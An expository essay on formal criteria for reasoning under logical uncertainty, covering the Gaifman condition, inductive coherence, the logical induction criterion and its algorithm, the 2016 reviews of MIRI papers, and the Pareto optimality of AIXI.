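No program can approximate such a P. Suppose M did. A technique due to Gödel lets us write a self-referential sentence G: "M's probability for this sentence is 1/2 or less at infinitely many stages." If G is true, M's probabilities for it approach 1, so they are 1/2 or less at only finitely many stages, and G is false. If G is false, they approach 0, so they are 1/2 or less at infinitely many stages, and G is true. Both cases are contradictory, so we must give up at least one of computable approximation, coherence in the limit and the Gaifman condition.

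The Gaifman condition is still consistent. Hutter and colleagues had their own desiderata, including learning in the limit and the confirmation of general hypotheses. They proved that probabilities satisfying all of them exist, although no program can approximate their construction.

### The stronger result of Sawin and Demski

The proof above applies the Gaifman condition to sentences with any number of quantifiers. The version in *Logical Induction* covers only Π₁ sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture, where a computer can check each instance. A program can approximate the truth about all of them by giving each one probability 1 until it finds a counterexample and 0 from then on, so the argument with G no longer works. The difficulty reappears with Π₂ sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", such as "for every number there is a larger pair of primes that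 differ by 2".

If a program's beliefs converge to certainty in every true Π₁ sentence and satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then the program must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences. Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up this result in July 2013, after a workshop at MIRI, and MIRI released their report in December 2014.

Another self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let H be "For every k, M's probability for this sentence falls below 1/k at some stage after stage k." Suppose H is false. Then for some k, M's probability for H is at least 1/k at every stage after stage k. That is a true Π₁ sentence, since a computer can check each stage, so M's probability for it approaches 1. But it implies that H is false, so M's probability for H must approach 0, which contradicts its staying at 1/k or above. Therefore H is true. M's probability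 for H then falls below 1/k at some stage after stage k, for every k, and since this probability converges, its limit is 0 even though H is true.

Non-dogmatism rules this out, because true axioms cannot disprove a true sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe the result as a conflict among four desiderata: computable approximation, non-dogmatism, the Gaifman condition and a very weak form of coherence in the limit. Full coherence in the limit conflicts with computable approximation and the Gaifman condition even without non-dogmatism.

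### Which demand should give way

No program can approximate a reasoner that satisfies both coherence and the full Gaifman condition, even in the limit. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, but programs can approximate it in the limit. One could drop the requirement of computable approximation and treat the reasoner as a pure ideal, but by that standard no program would count as a good reasoner, however much time it had.

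Another option is to drop coherence. The post *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* gives an argument in this direction, although its author doesn't accept the conclusion. No computable probability distribution is coherent with respect to first-order logic, and any computable distribution assigns a total probability of zero to the logically consistent outcomes. Ordinary logic may therefore be the wrong standard for a limited reasoner's beliefs. This is a reason not to require coherence at any particular time, but it is less persuasive against requiring coherence in the limit, which programs can achieve.

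The Gaifman condition is the best candidate for removal. It conflicts with a strict form of non-dogmatism even when computability is not an issue. Hutter and colleagues discuss a strong version of Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle, which gives a nonzero probability to every sentence that is true in some model. For each number n, Peano arithmetic proves that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction, so coherence and the Gaifman condition require certainty that no number does, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is therefore true in some unusual models of the axioms, and the strong principle requires a nonzero probability for it. Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and weaken the principle.

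A reasoner that violates the Gaifman condition may keep some doubt about a true generalization forever, but a computable, weakly coherent reasoner that satisfies it must end up certain of something false, which seems much worse. The intuition about Goldbach's conjecture also supports only growing confidence, which need not approach certainty. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* is computable, approximately coherent and non-dogmatic, so it fails the Gaifman condition.

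Formalizing the demands differently can also remove an apparent conflict. Suppose a reasoner starts from a computable prior and does a Bayesian update on each theorem that someone proves to it. A "troll" who chooses the order of the theorems may be able to push the reasoner's probabilities up and down forever. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's solution, which draws sentences at random and rejects any that are inconsistent in propositional logic with those already accepted. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it is ever accepted. This sampling method was already known, but Eisenstat contributed a new interpretation of the sequence and a way of updating on it, under which the beliefs cannot be trolled and converge to a coherent distribution.

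### Respecting logical relations before proof

A reasoner can be coherent in the limit and still give useless probabilities whenever they are needed. Suppose a program f, given a number, outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. The claims "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1" exclude each other, so their probabilities should add up to at most 100%. A reasoner that is coherent in the limit could give 100% to both until it had finished running f.

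*Uniform Coherence* proposes a stronger demand, which its authors later renamed inductive coherence. It concerns lists of sentences that a program can write out quickly, meaning that the nth sentence appears within a time polynomial in n. M is inductively coherent if

1. Mₙ(⊥) → 0, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction.
2. Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever each sentence on such a list provably implies the next.
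3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1 whenever, for every n, it is provable that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

The conditions concern the probability M assigns to the nth sentence at stage n, so M cannot rely on proving each sentence first. Let φₙ be the nth theorem on a list that can be generated quickly but whose shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially, and let ψₙ and χₙ both be ⊥. Exactly one of the three sentences is then true, so conditions 1 and 3 force Mₙ(φₙ) toward 1. M must therefore assign probabilities near 1 to later theorems on the list long before it could prove them one by one. A list may also repeat a single sentence forever, and Garrabrant and colleagues use this case to prove that an inductively coherent reasoner is coherent in the limit.

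Their algorithm modifies an earlier one of Demski's. It draws random programs, favoring simple ones, and treats each program's output as a set of claims about which sentences are true. It accepts the claims if they are consistent with everything accepted so far, and otherwise discards the program. The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process eventually accepts it. No computer can carry out the process exactly, because none can always recognize consistency, but the algorithm approximates it.

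### Learning frequencies when answers arrive late

Inductive coherence doesn't require a reasoner to assign 10% probability to each possible value of a distant digit of pi. To get probabilities that match frequencies, Garrabrant and colleagues used a different framework, online learning, in which a learner makes a series of predictions with advice from a pool of forecasters. Because some computations take a long time, the learner may receive the results after delays that grow without bound.

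These delays can defeat the usual method of trusting whichever forecaster has the best record. Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides every question in a run, and the learner sees the result only when the run is over. The right forecast is always 50%. The first four runs contain 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 questions. If the coin lands tails three times and then heads, a forecaster who always gives heads 100% has a total squared error of 111, compared with about 278 for one who always says 50%. The learner would then follow the first forecaster through the next run of 10,000 questions, with an even chance of being wrong about all of them.

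If the learner instead counts only one question from each run, the outcomes are independent. Over many runs, the forecaster who always predicts heads averages a squared error of about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the one who says 50%. The paper's algorithm is based on this idea. If the pool includes a Bayes-optimal forecaster, one whose expected error is as low as possible given the results so far, the algorithm's predictions converge to that forecaster's. The paper gives only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

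If A implies B, a reasoner should give B at least the probability of A. If 90% of similar claims have been true and the reasoner knows nothing else, it should give a new claim 90%. Each demand is reasonable, but an algorithm that enforces one can interfere with the other. In April 2016, MIRI announced an algorithm for each and reported that neither method seemed to help with the other problem. The bounded imitation of Solomonoff induction had already run into this conflict on the Benford sentences, where the programs that stayed consistent with their own earlier guesses gave the wrong frequencies.

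### The 2016 reviews

The Open Philanthropy Project, which was deciding whether to fund MIRI, asked outside experts and its own technical advisers to assess three papers, including the two just described. Their verdicts, collected in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), were mostly unenthusiastic. Nate Soares, a coauthor of both papers, answered them point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

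An internal reviewer pointed out that an inductively coherent system could be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. Like the Benford test, inductive coherence constrains a reasoner's answers only in the limit, so no finite record of those answers can show that the reasoner fails either one.

An external reviewer considered someone who has to act soon and can therefore only use Mₙ(φ) for a small n. The reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm can determine how close such a value is to its limit. This is correct, because a program that could recognize when Mₙ(φ) was within 1/4 of its limit could be used to separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do for Peano arithmetic. One would wait for that stage and check whether the value was above 1/2, as it would be for every provable sentence, or below 1/2,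 as it would be for every refutable one.

Soares did not dispute the limits of asymptotic guarantees. He wrote that the work used simple mathematical models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, and that MIRI was starting from ideals like Solomonoff induction and "working inwards", not looking for practical algorithms. The external reviewer had also complained that the algorithm's running time is double-exponential. To Soares, that mainly meant the algorithm was computable, which was progress over ideals that are not. Hutter and colleagues had made a similar argument for asymptotic results in general, saying that it is usually much easier to prove these first and improve on them later. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it means accepting that a user learns nothing from a passed test about the answers the reasoner will give by any particular date.

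A reviewer of the paper on delays found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unbounded computing power when the question arises from a lack of it, and also found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his coauthor Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. An internal reviewer objected to assuming a Bayes-optimal forecaster. This assumption in effect means that whatever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well, which removes much of what makes the problem hard. Soares granted that the result was not large, but argued that it was less trivial than the reviewers thought, because standard methods fail in cases like the coin runs.

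Another reviewer wanted natural examples where inductive coherence gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods don't. Soares accepted this as a weakness of the paper and offered one example. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms. If a prior treats them as independent and gives each a probability of 90%, the first 44 together have a probability below 1%, and all of them together have a probability of zero. Evidence can't raise a probability of zero, so a reasoner with this prior can never come to believe Peano arithmetic. Both a straightforward application of Solomonoff induction to logical sentences and Demski's original prior have this fault.

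The most basic complaint was that nobody had explained why these were the right properties. In particular, the external reviewer asked why anyone should care about lists in which each sentence implies the next. Garrabrant and colleagues use such lists to prove that if no two sentences in an infinite list can be true together, their probabilities shrink toward 0. This should hold, since at most 100 of the sentences can have a probability of 1% or more. The proof uses the sentences "at least one of the first n is true". Each of these implies the next, so by condition 2 their probabilities converge, and the amount each new sentence adds must shrink toward 0. Condition 2 therefore has a sensible consequence, but this doesn't show that a list of such consequences captures good reasoning, so the reviewer was right to ask for more.

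Soares replied that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. He was interested in the relationship between them, because the simple methods for meeting two reasonable demands had turned out not to fit together. Before the reviews, he gave a 60% chance that outside reviewers would rate the coherence paper "meh". His argument is a good defense of listing desiderata to find problems, but it gives no independent reason to think the listed properties are the right ones. Later in 2016, *Logical Induction* provided stronger support by deriving ten of the desiderata from a single criterion.

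## Logical induction: one criterion from which many desiderata follow

De Finetti's ban on Dutch books is too strict for any reasoner who has to calculate. Hacking and Eells wanted a weaker ban, and Garrabrant and colleagues supply one in *Logical Induction*. Their ban allows a reasoner to lose some bets to people who know more, and forbids only beliefs that let a fast betting program win unlimited money while risking a limited amount.

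### Prices, theorems and traders

The criterion treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% is an offer to buy or sell shares at 30 cents. The reasoner posts new prices every day, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n. The whole sequence of prices is a market, and some program must be able to compute it.

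Each day, a second program adds a finite number of theorems to a public list, and it never removes any. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to give theorems high prices long before they appear on the list.

A trader is a program that places orders against these prices. It must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, so it can run for longer on later days but cannot search through exponentially many proofs. Its orders may depend on the day's prices, but only continuously. For example, a trader may buy a full share below 49 cents, none above 50 cents, and an amount that falls steadily from one share to zero in between. It may not switch abruptly from a full share to none at 50 cents.

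On any given day, many ways of labeling sentences true or false are still compatible with the public list. These are the day's plausible worlds. (Compatibility here means only that the labels respect "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check.) Let Hₙ be a trader's cash and shares after day n, and let W(Hₙ) be what they are worth in the world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(Hₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, ... and W is a plausible world on day n }

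has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it, and a reasoner with such a market is a logical inductor.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the sentence joins the public list on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. After nine days it has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. From day 10 every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so after 100 days the trader is $50 ahead. The trader has exploited the market, because its gains keep growing and its loss could never exceed $4.50.

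The bookie who knows a digit of pi does not exploit anyone in this sense, because buying a share in the right value at 10 cents gains 90 cents only once. Even a trader with a million stored digits can gain at most $900,000, so its profit is still bounded. To exploit a reasoner who gives every distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7, a program would need a fast way to predict such digits forever.

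A trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable, but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of proved sentences, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

### How a desideratum becomes a trader

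Let A₁, A₂, ... and B₁, B₂, ... be two lists of sentences that a program can write out quickly, and suppose that for each n it is provable that exactly one of Aₙ and Bₙ is true. A good reasoner's prices for each pair should sum to about $1, even if it cannot tell which sentence is true. Suppose the prices keep summing to 80 cents instead.

A trader can buy one share of each sentence in a pair for a total of 80 cents and be sure that the two shares are together worth $1, because exactly one of the sentences is true. But the public list may not yet rule out worlds where both are false, so if the trader bought a new pair every day, its worst plausible loss could grow forever. It therefore buys one pair, waits until the list implies that exactly one of the two sentences is true, and then buys another. It never has more than 80 cents at stake, and each settled pair adds 20 cents to its worth in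 every plausible world. After 1,000 settled pairs it is $200 ahead, and it can continue in the same way.

A logical inductor's prices therefore cannot keep summing to 80 cents. The same argument works for any fixed gap, and if the sum is too high, the trader sells both shares instead of buying them. So Pₙ(Aₙ) + Pₙ(Bₙ) must converge to 1. Checking what the list implies can take a long time, but a trader can run a limited number of steps each day and wait until the check finishes.

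Logical inductors come to believe theorems early, as inductive coherence also requires, because another patient trader could otherwise exploit them. If the day-n price of the nth theorem on a quickly generated list did not converge to $1, this trader could repeatedly buy a theorem at a discount and wait for its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, Hardy has reason to believe the next one before he can prove it.

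The 10% probability for a digit of pi follows in a similar way. The argument uses a variant of the irreducible pattern, with weights in place of selected sentences. Let tᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence in a sequence is provable and 0 if it is disprovable. Consider any weights w₁, w₂, ... between 0 and 1 that have an infinite sum and that a fast program can generate, using the market's prices if it likes. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for all such weights,

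(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + ... + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ) → p.

Suppose the sentences say that certain distant digits of pi are 7s, and p is 0.10. If the prices do not converge to 10 cents, they must be off by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, either too low or too high. Say they fall below 6 cents infinitely often. A trader buys its full amount when the price is below 6 cents, less as the price rises above that, and nothing at 8 cents or more. It never holds more than one share in total across sentences that have not yet been decided.

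The definition guarantees that about 10% of the trader's shares pay out, because the amounts it buys are themselves weights that a fast program generates from the prices. Without this guarantee, 7s could be rarer on the days when it buys, and it could lose money. Once the fraction that pays out stays above 9%, the trader gains at least 1 cent per share on average, minus at most $1 in total for shares not yet settled. Its gains grow without limit, so no logical inductor can keep making this mistake. By the same theorem, the prices of the Benford sentences must converge to 0.301 if those sentences are pseudorandom relative to the market's prices.

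Calibration is harder to guarantee, because a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. Suppose distant digits of pi replace the coin tosses in the earlier example, and each digit determines whether a whole run of sentences is true or false, with runs of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 sentences. The right forecast for every sentence is still 50%, but if the first three runs are false and the fourth is true, 90% of the sentences so far are true. If the fifth run is false, the figure drops to 9%. The criterion implies a weaker property than ordinary calibration. Among the sentences that a logical inductor prices near 50 cents, the frequency of true ones converges to about 50% if it converges at all, and otherwise comes close to 50% infinitely often.

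### Setting prices that no trader can beat

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues meets the criterion, which requires it to withstand infinitely many traders who all see its prices before they trade. It can do this because it simulates the traders before it sets the prices.

In the simplest case, there is one trader and one sentence. For each possible price, the algorithm can work out how many shares the trader would buy, counting sales as negative purchases. It then considers the rule "add the number of shares to the price, but stay between 0 and 1". Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the price, this rule is continuous, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one price unchanged. At such a price, the trader makes no trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0, so it cannot profit. With many sentences, the same argument applies to all the prices at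 once.

Exact fixed points may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader's gains over all days then total less than $1.

This can fail without continuity. For example, if a trader buys a share of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, it trades at every price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. If the nth sentence on a list says that its own price on day n is below 80 cents, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences converge to 80 cents, ending up so close that no fast trader can predict which side they will fall on.

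The algorithm pools all the traders. It lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit, so that every fast trader appears, and lets the kth trader on the list join on day k. Each trader enters in several versions, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the algorithm scales down any order that could exceed the budget. The version of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b) in the pool.

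With these weights, all the versions together can lose at most $2. If some fast trader exploited the market, a version of it with a large enough budget would too, and that version's winnings would have no upper limit. The pool would gain a fixed fraction of those winnings, minus at most $2, so its gains would have no upper limit either. But the algorithm sets prices so that the pool never gains more than $1. Therefore no fast trader exploits the market.

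A pool of two traders shows how trading produces learning. Suppose one has a weight of 1/2 and orders 0.6 − x shares of a sentence at price x, and the other has a weight of 1/4 and orders 0.3 − x. Their combined order is 0.375 − 0.75x, which is zero at 50 cents. At that price the first trader buys 0.05 shares after weighting, and the second sells 0.05. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first gains 2.5 cents at the second's expense. Traders who keep losing run out of money and stop affecting the prices. *Logical Induction* keeps the weights fixed and relies on budgets to limit the influence of losing traders. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) sketches the same proof for a version in which a successful trader's share of the pool grows.

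This design also avoids the fault that made the imitation of Solomonoff induction fail the Benford test, because a trader doesn't have to predict anything. It can profit from a pair of prices that sum to 80 cents without assigning a probability to either sentence, while other traders deal with the frequencies.

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass some calibration tests by a similar fixed-point argument. Meeting the logical induction criterion does require knowledge, because the pool contains every fast method of finding a pattern, and one of those methods could exploit prices that failed to reflect a lasting pattern.

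### Ten derived properties as evidence

Garrabrant and colleagues aimed to satisfy only two of their 17 desiderata, that the method be computable and that no one be able to run a Dutch book against it in practice, but found that ten others followed. They regard this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about logic, just as the many good properties that follow from avoiding Dutch books support Bayesian probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the abridged version by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), repeats the argument.

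The derivations are evidence about the criterion. They add nothing to the case for a particular reasoner, because anyone who has proved that a reasoner meets the criterion already knows that it has the ten properties. But they do limit the criterion's false-pass rate. A candidate that lacks any of the ten properties also fails the criterion, so the criterion's false-pass rate cannot be higher than that of the strictest of the ten.

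The ten properties are not strictly held-out tests, because philosophers and statisticians had been proposing them since at least 1950. Garrabrant and several coauthors had also spent the previous year trying to get two of them, frequencies and respect for logical relations, from a single algorithm. They probably would not have announced a criterion that did not imply both.

Still, they had much less room to fit the criterion to the list than a designer has to fit an algorithm to a test. The criterion is one sentence long once its terms are defined. It has few adjustable parts, mainly the limits on traders' speed and the form of their orders, and none of them corresponds to a particular desideratum, so nobody could have hard-coded ten properties into it one by one. The algorithm A_{L,T}, by contrast, has the observed frequency of similar sentences written into its scoring rule, so its success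 on the Benford test is less surprising.

There was more freedom in turning informal demands into theorems. In several cases, the criterion implies something weaker than one would naturally have asked for.

| Informal demand | What a logical inductor guarantees |
|---|---|
| Be calibrated | Among sentences with prices near p, the frequency of true ones converges to about p if it converges; otherwise it comes close to p infinitely often |
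| Avoid 0 and 1 without a proof | An undecidable sentence has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1, but its price on a given day may be 0 or 1 |
| Roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Conditional prices, capped at 100%, form another logical inductor; without the cap, an early one could be 1,200% |
| Know what it knows | Its beliefs about its own current prices become accurate, except for prices very close to the threshold in question |
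| Expect later beliefs to be better | If it supposes that it will later give a claim more than p, it now gives the claim at least about p, provided the supposition is slightly blurred |

The blurring in the last row is justified because a sentence can state that its own future price will be below 50 cents. A reasoner who supposes that the price will be exactly 50 cents should then conclude that the sentence is false. It is harder to argue that the weakened demand in the second row is what people originally meant. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical inductors break the literal rule against unproved certainty, and that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well their algorithm meets some of the demands.

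Consequences that were not on the list are better evidence, because nobody had chosen the criterion to produce them. One example is how a logical inductor prices self-referential sentences, and another is how it prices claims that axioms are consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" converges to $1. "Logical Induction" points out that this is unimpressive alone, since an algorithm that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction would do the same. But if a program can quickly list an endless series of inconsistent theories, the inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is consistent" converges to 0, even if the contradictions take far longer to find. The simpler algorithm fails this second test. These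 theorems are not a random sample either, because the researchers chose which consequences to look for.

If a fast method can find a lasting pattern in the reasoner's errors, a trader can use that method to make money. Calibration, correct frequencies, approximate coherence and self-knowledge each forbid some such pattern, which is why they all follow from the one criterion. They are therefore closer to one test in several forms than to independent tests.

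The algorithm does not clearly satisfy the other five desiderata. The Gaifman condition conflicts with properties the algorithm has. The algorithm is also inefficient, and it does not focus its computation on claims that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well it handles old evidence and questions about mathematical falsehoods. For example, a mathematician in 1993 could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A logical inductor may have reasonable beliefs about such a question before the theorem is proved, but no theorem guarantees this. The algorithm finds new theories by going through every fast method of detecting patterns, which explains little about how a scientist like Einstein comes up with one.

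The derivations are therefore good evidence that the criterion is a demanding test of whether a reasoner eventually notices patterns, but much weaker evidence that it covers the rest of good reasoning.

### Wrong answers that pass

A logical inductor can say anything at all for any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both meet the criterion or neither does. They give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. The ruined market is still a logical inductor, because a trader can buy or sell only finitely many shares that day, and a finite gain isn't exploitation. (A full proof also has to deal with traders whose later orders depend on the altered prices.)

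The same holds if the bad prices last for a trillion days. As with the Benford test, no finite record of answers shows whether a reasoner meets the criterion. Establishing that requires analyzing the program and proving a theorem about it, as "Logical Induction" does for its algorithm.

There is also no program that can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays within a given margin of $1. The reason is similar to the one for inductive coherence. Such a program would let us decide which sentences are provable in Peano arithmetic, and no program can do that.

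Under the theorems about "timely" learning, the nth sentence on a list has a good price by day n, however long its proof, but only from some unknown day onward. "Logical Induction" calls the algorithm's running time "abysmal". It compares the algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but which helped inspire practical methods that combine many predictors.

### Right answers that fail

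A reasoner can also fail the criterion by knowing too much. Suppose an endless sequence of theorems is quick to write but slow to prove, so that the number not yet on the public list keeps growing. A reasoner fails if it knows that all of them are theorems, perhaps from a stronger set of axioms, and prices each one at $1 from the start.

On each day n, a trader sells one share of the nth theorem for $1. It cannot lose money, because the most it can owe is the dollar it received. Until the theorem appears on the public list, it is false in some plausible worlds, where the trader keeps the dollar. If all the sold theorems not yet listed can be false together in one plausible world, the trader's worth in that world equals the number of those theorems, which grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market under the definition, even though it never makes a profit in reality.

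Prices that approach $1 too quickly have the same problem. If the nth theorem costs 1 − 1/n² dollars on day n, the trader's losses on all its sales add up to less than $1.65, so it still takes a limited risk for unlimited plausible gains. On a list like this, a logical inductor's prices have to approach $1 so slowly that the shortfalls add up to infinity, as they do at 1 − 1/n dollars.

So meeting the criterion is not, strictly speaking, a necessary condition of good reasoning. Counting only gains that a trader has in every plausible world would fix this, because this trader could then no longer exploit the reasoner who knows the theorems. But a program with the right answers for one stream of theorems written into it would also meet this weaker criterion. The criterion as stated applies to only one stream at a time. A better safeguard against hard-coding is to require a single method that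 works for every computable stream. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* already meets this requirement, since it takes the stream as an input, and stored answers about one stream would not help with the next.

### Choosing what to think about

A user cannot direct a logical inductor to work on a particular question, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The algorithm updates its prices for a growing collection of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to steer it toward the ones relevant to that question. In the discussion of Yuan's post, Corfield found this disappointing because he thought one of the most interesting questions in the field was what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture.

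Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor can at least learn some analogies. Suppose two lists of sentences concern different kinds of mathematical object, but the nth sentences of the two lists are usually both true or both false. The inductor will come to give each such pair similar prices, unless it has found a better way to predict whether the sentences are true. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as two matching lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. But he added that if mathematicians have some procedure for making accurate creative leaps, a fast program could presumably use it to trade, which would force the prices to become at least as accurate. This reply is sound if such a program exists, but it doesn't explain what the procedure is. The 2017 version of the paper concedes that the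 way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* objects that the method does not exploit the structure of first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there is", and that it does not readily extend beyond formal logic. The first point is correct, because the algorithm treats a sentence beginning with "for every x" as a single unit and learns how it relates to its instances only from the theorems it receives. Garrabrant and colleagues present this as a strength. In their illustration, the algorithm receives only facts such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and arrives at accurate beliefs about all of arithmetic. This generality presumably makes the algorithm slower, because it has to discover rules that a designer could have built in. On the second point, they suggested in 2016 that the sentences could also describe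 the bits of a webcam image, but they left the idea for future work.

Logical induction also concerns only beliefs, but an agent has to act. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes a comparable criterion for decisions. Each hypothesis recommends actions and predicts the reward for taking them. Roughly, an agent meets the criterion if it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. Agents with limited computing power can meet it, and the paper supports it in the same way as *Logical Induction*, by deriving desirable patterns of behavior from a single condition. The new criterion also has a familiar weakness, since an agent can meet it and still not begin testing a given hypothesis for a trillion days.

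No successor has made the original obsolete. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

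## Pareto optimality for universal agents: a test that every policy passes

AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But every agent has this property, including one that does nothing.

### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. AIXI considers all computable environments. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far.

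Later rewards count for less. In the examples below, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step before, and the total is scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. Let V(π, ν) be the expected value of policy π in environment ν, and let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. AIXI gives ν a prior weight w(ν) of about 2^(−K(ν)), so an environment with a 10-bit program has about 1,000 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. It follows the policy that maximizes

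w(ν₁)V(π, ν₁) + w(ν₂)V(π, ν₂) + w(ν₃)V(π, ν₃) + ...

over all computable environments. No program can compute this policy. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed the same sum as a measure of any agent's intelligence, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it that way, with AIXI as the upper bound by definition.

### Hutter's theorem

A policy tailored to one environment can easily beat AIXI there but will probably do worse elsewhere. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter therefore asks whether any policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it in this way. Hutter calls Pareto optimality "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal".

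The proof that AIXI passes is short. If a rival policy dominated AIXI's, the rival's weighted sum would be larger, because every environment has a positive weight. But AIXI's policy maximizes that sum, so no rival can dominate it.

### An environment to defend any policy

Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, they construct a "buddy" environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

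Suppose there are two actions, up and down. The policy Steady always chooses up. The policy Quitter chooses up twice and then down forever. In environment A, up pays 1 and down pays 0. Environment B pays 1 at each of the first two steps whatever the agent does. If the third action is down, B then pays 1 at every step from the third on, and if it is up, B pays 0 forever. The first two steps carry 19% of the total value, which gives these results:

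| Policy | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0.19 |
| Quitter | 0.19 | 1 |

Steady beats Quitter by 0.81 in A but loses to it by 0.81 in B, so it does not dominate Quitter.

The general proof works the same way. If a rival does better than a policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history that both could produce. The buddy environment replays the observations and rewards of that history. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the policy's, and 0 forever otherwise. Its program contains only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy is not. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the policy. Since this works against every rival, the policy is Pareto optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to policies that choose at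 random.

Pareto optimality is still a necessary condition of good reasoning, but only because every policy satisfies it. Its false-pass rate is 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds that AIXI is a good reasoner and gives no reason to prefer it to Quitter. Hutter's proof relies on AIXI maximizing something, which makes the result look more informative than it is. Trying the test on a deliberately bad policy would have shown that bad policies pass too.

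The test excludes some policies when the class of environments is small. If A were the only environment, Quitter would fail. Adding environments makes the test easier to pass, because a rival policy must do at least as well in every one of them to beat the policy being tested. The buddy environments need only finitely many states, so every policy passes even for classes much smaller than AIXI's. Even so, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results".

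### Taking the weights into account

Environment B is contrived, but it keeps Quitter Pareto optimal just as a simple environment would. Hutter also proved that AIXI passes a stricter test, balanced Pareto optimality, which requires that no rival policy's weighted gains exceed its weighted losses. If A has a weight of 0.01 and B a weight of 0.0001, switching from Quitter to Steady gains a weighted 0.0081 in A and loses 0.000081 in B. Quitter then fails the stricter test unless Steady loses enough in other environments to make up the difference.

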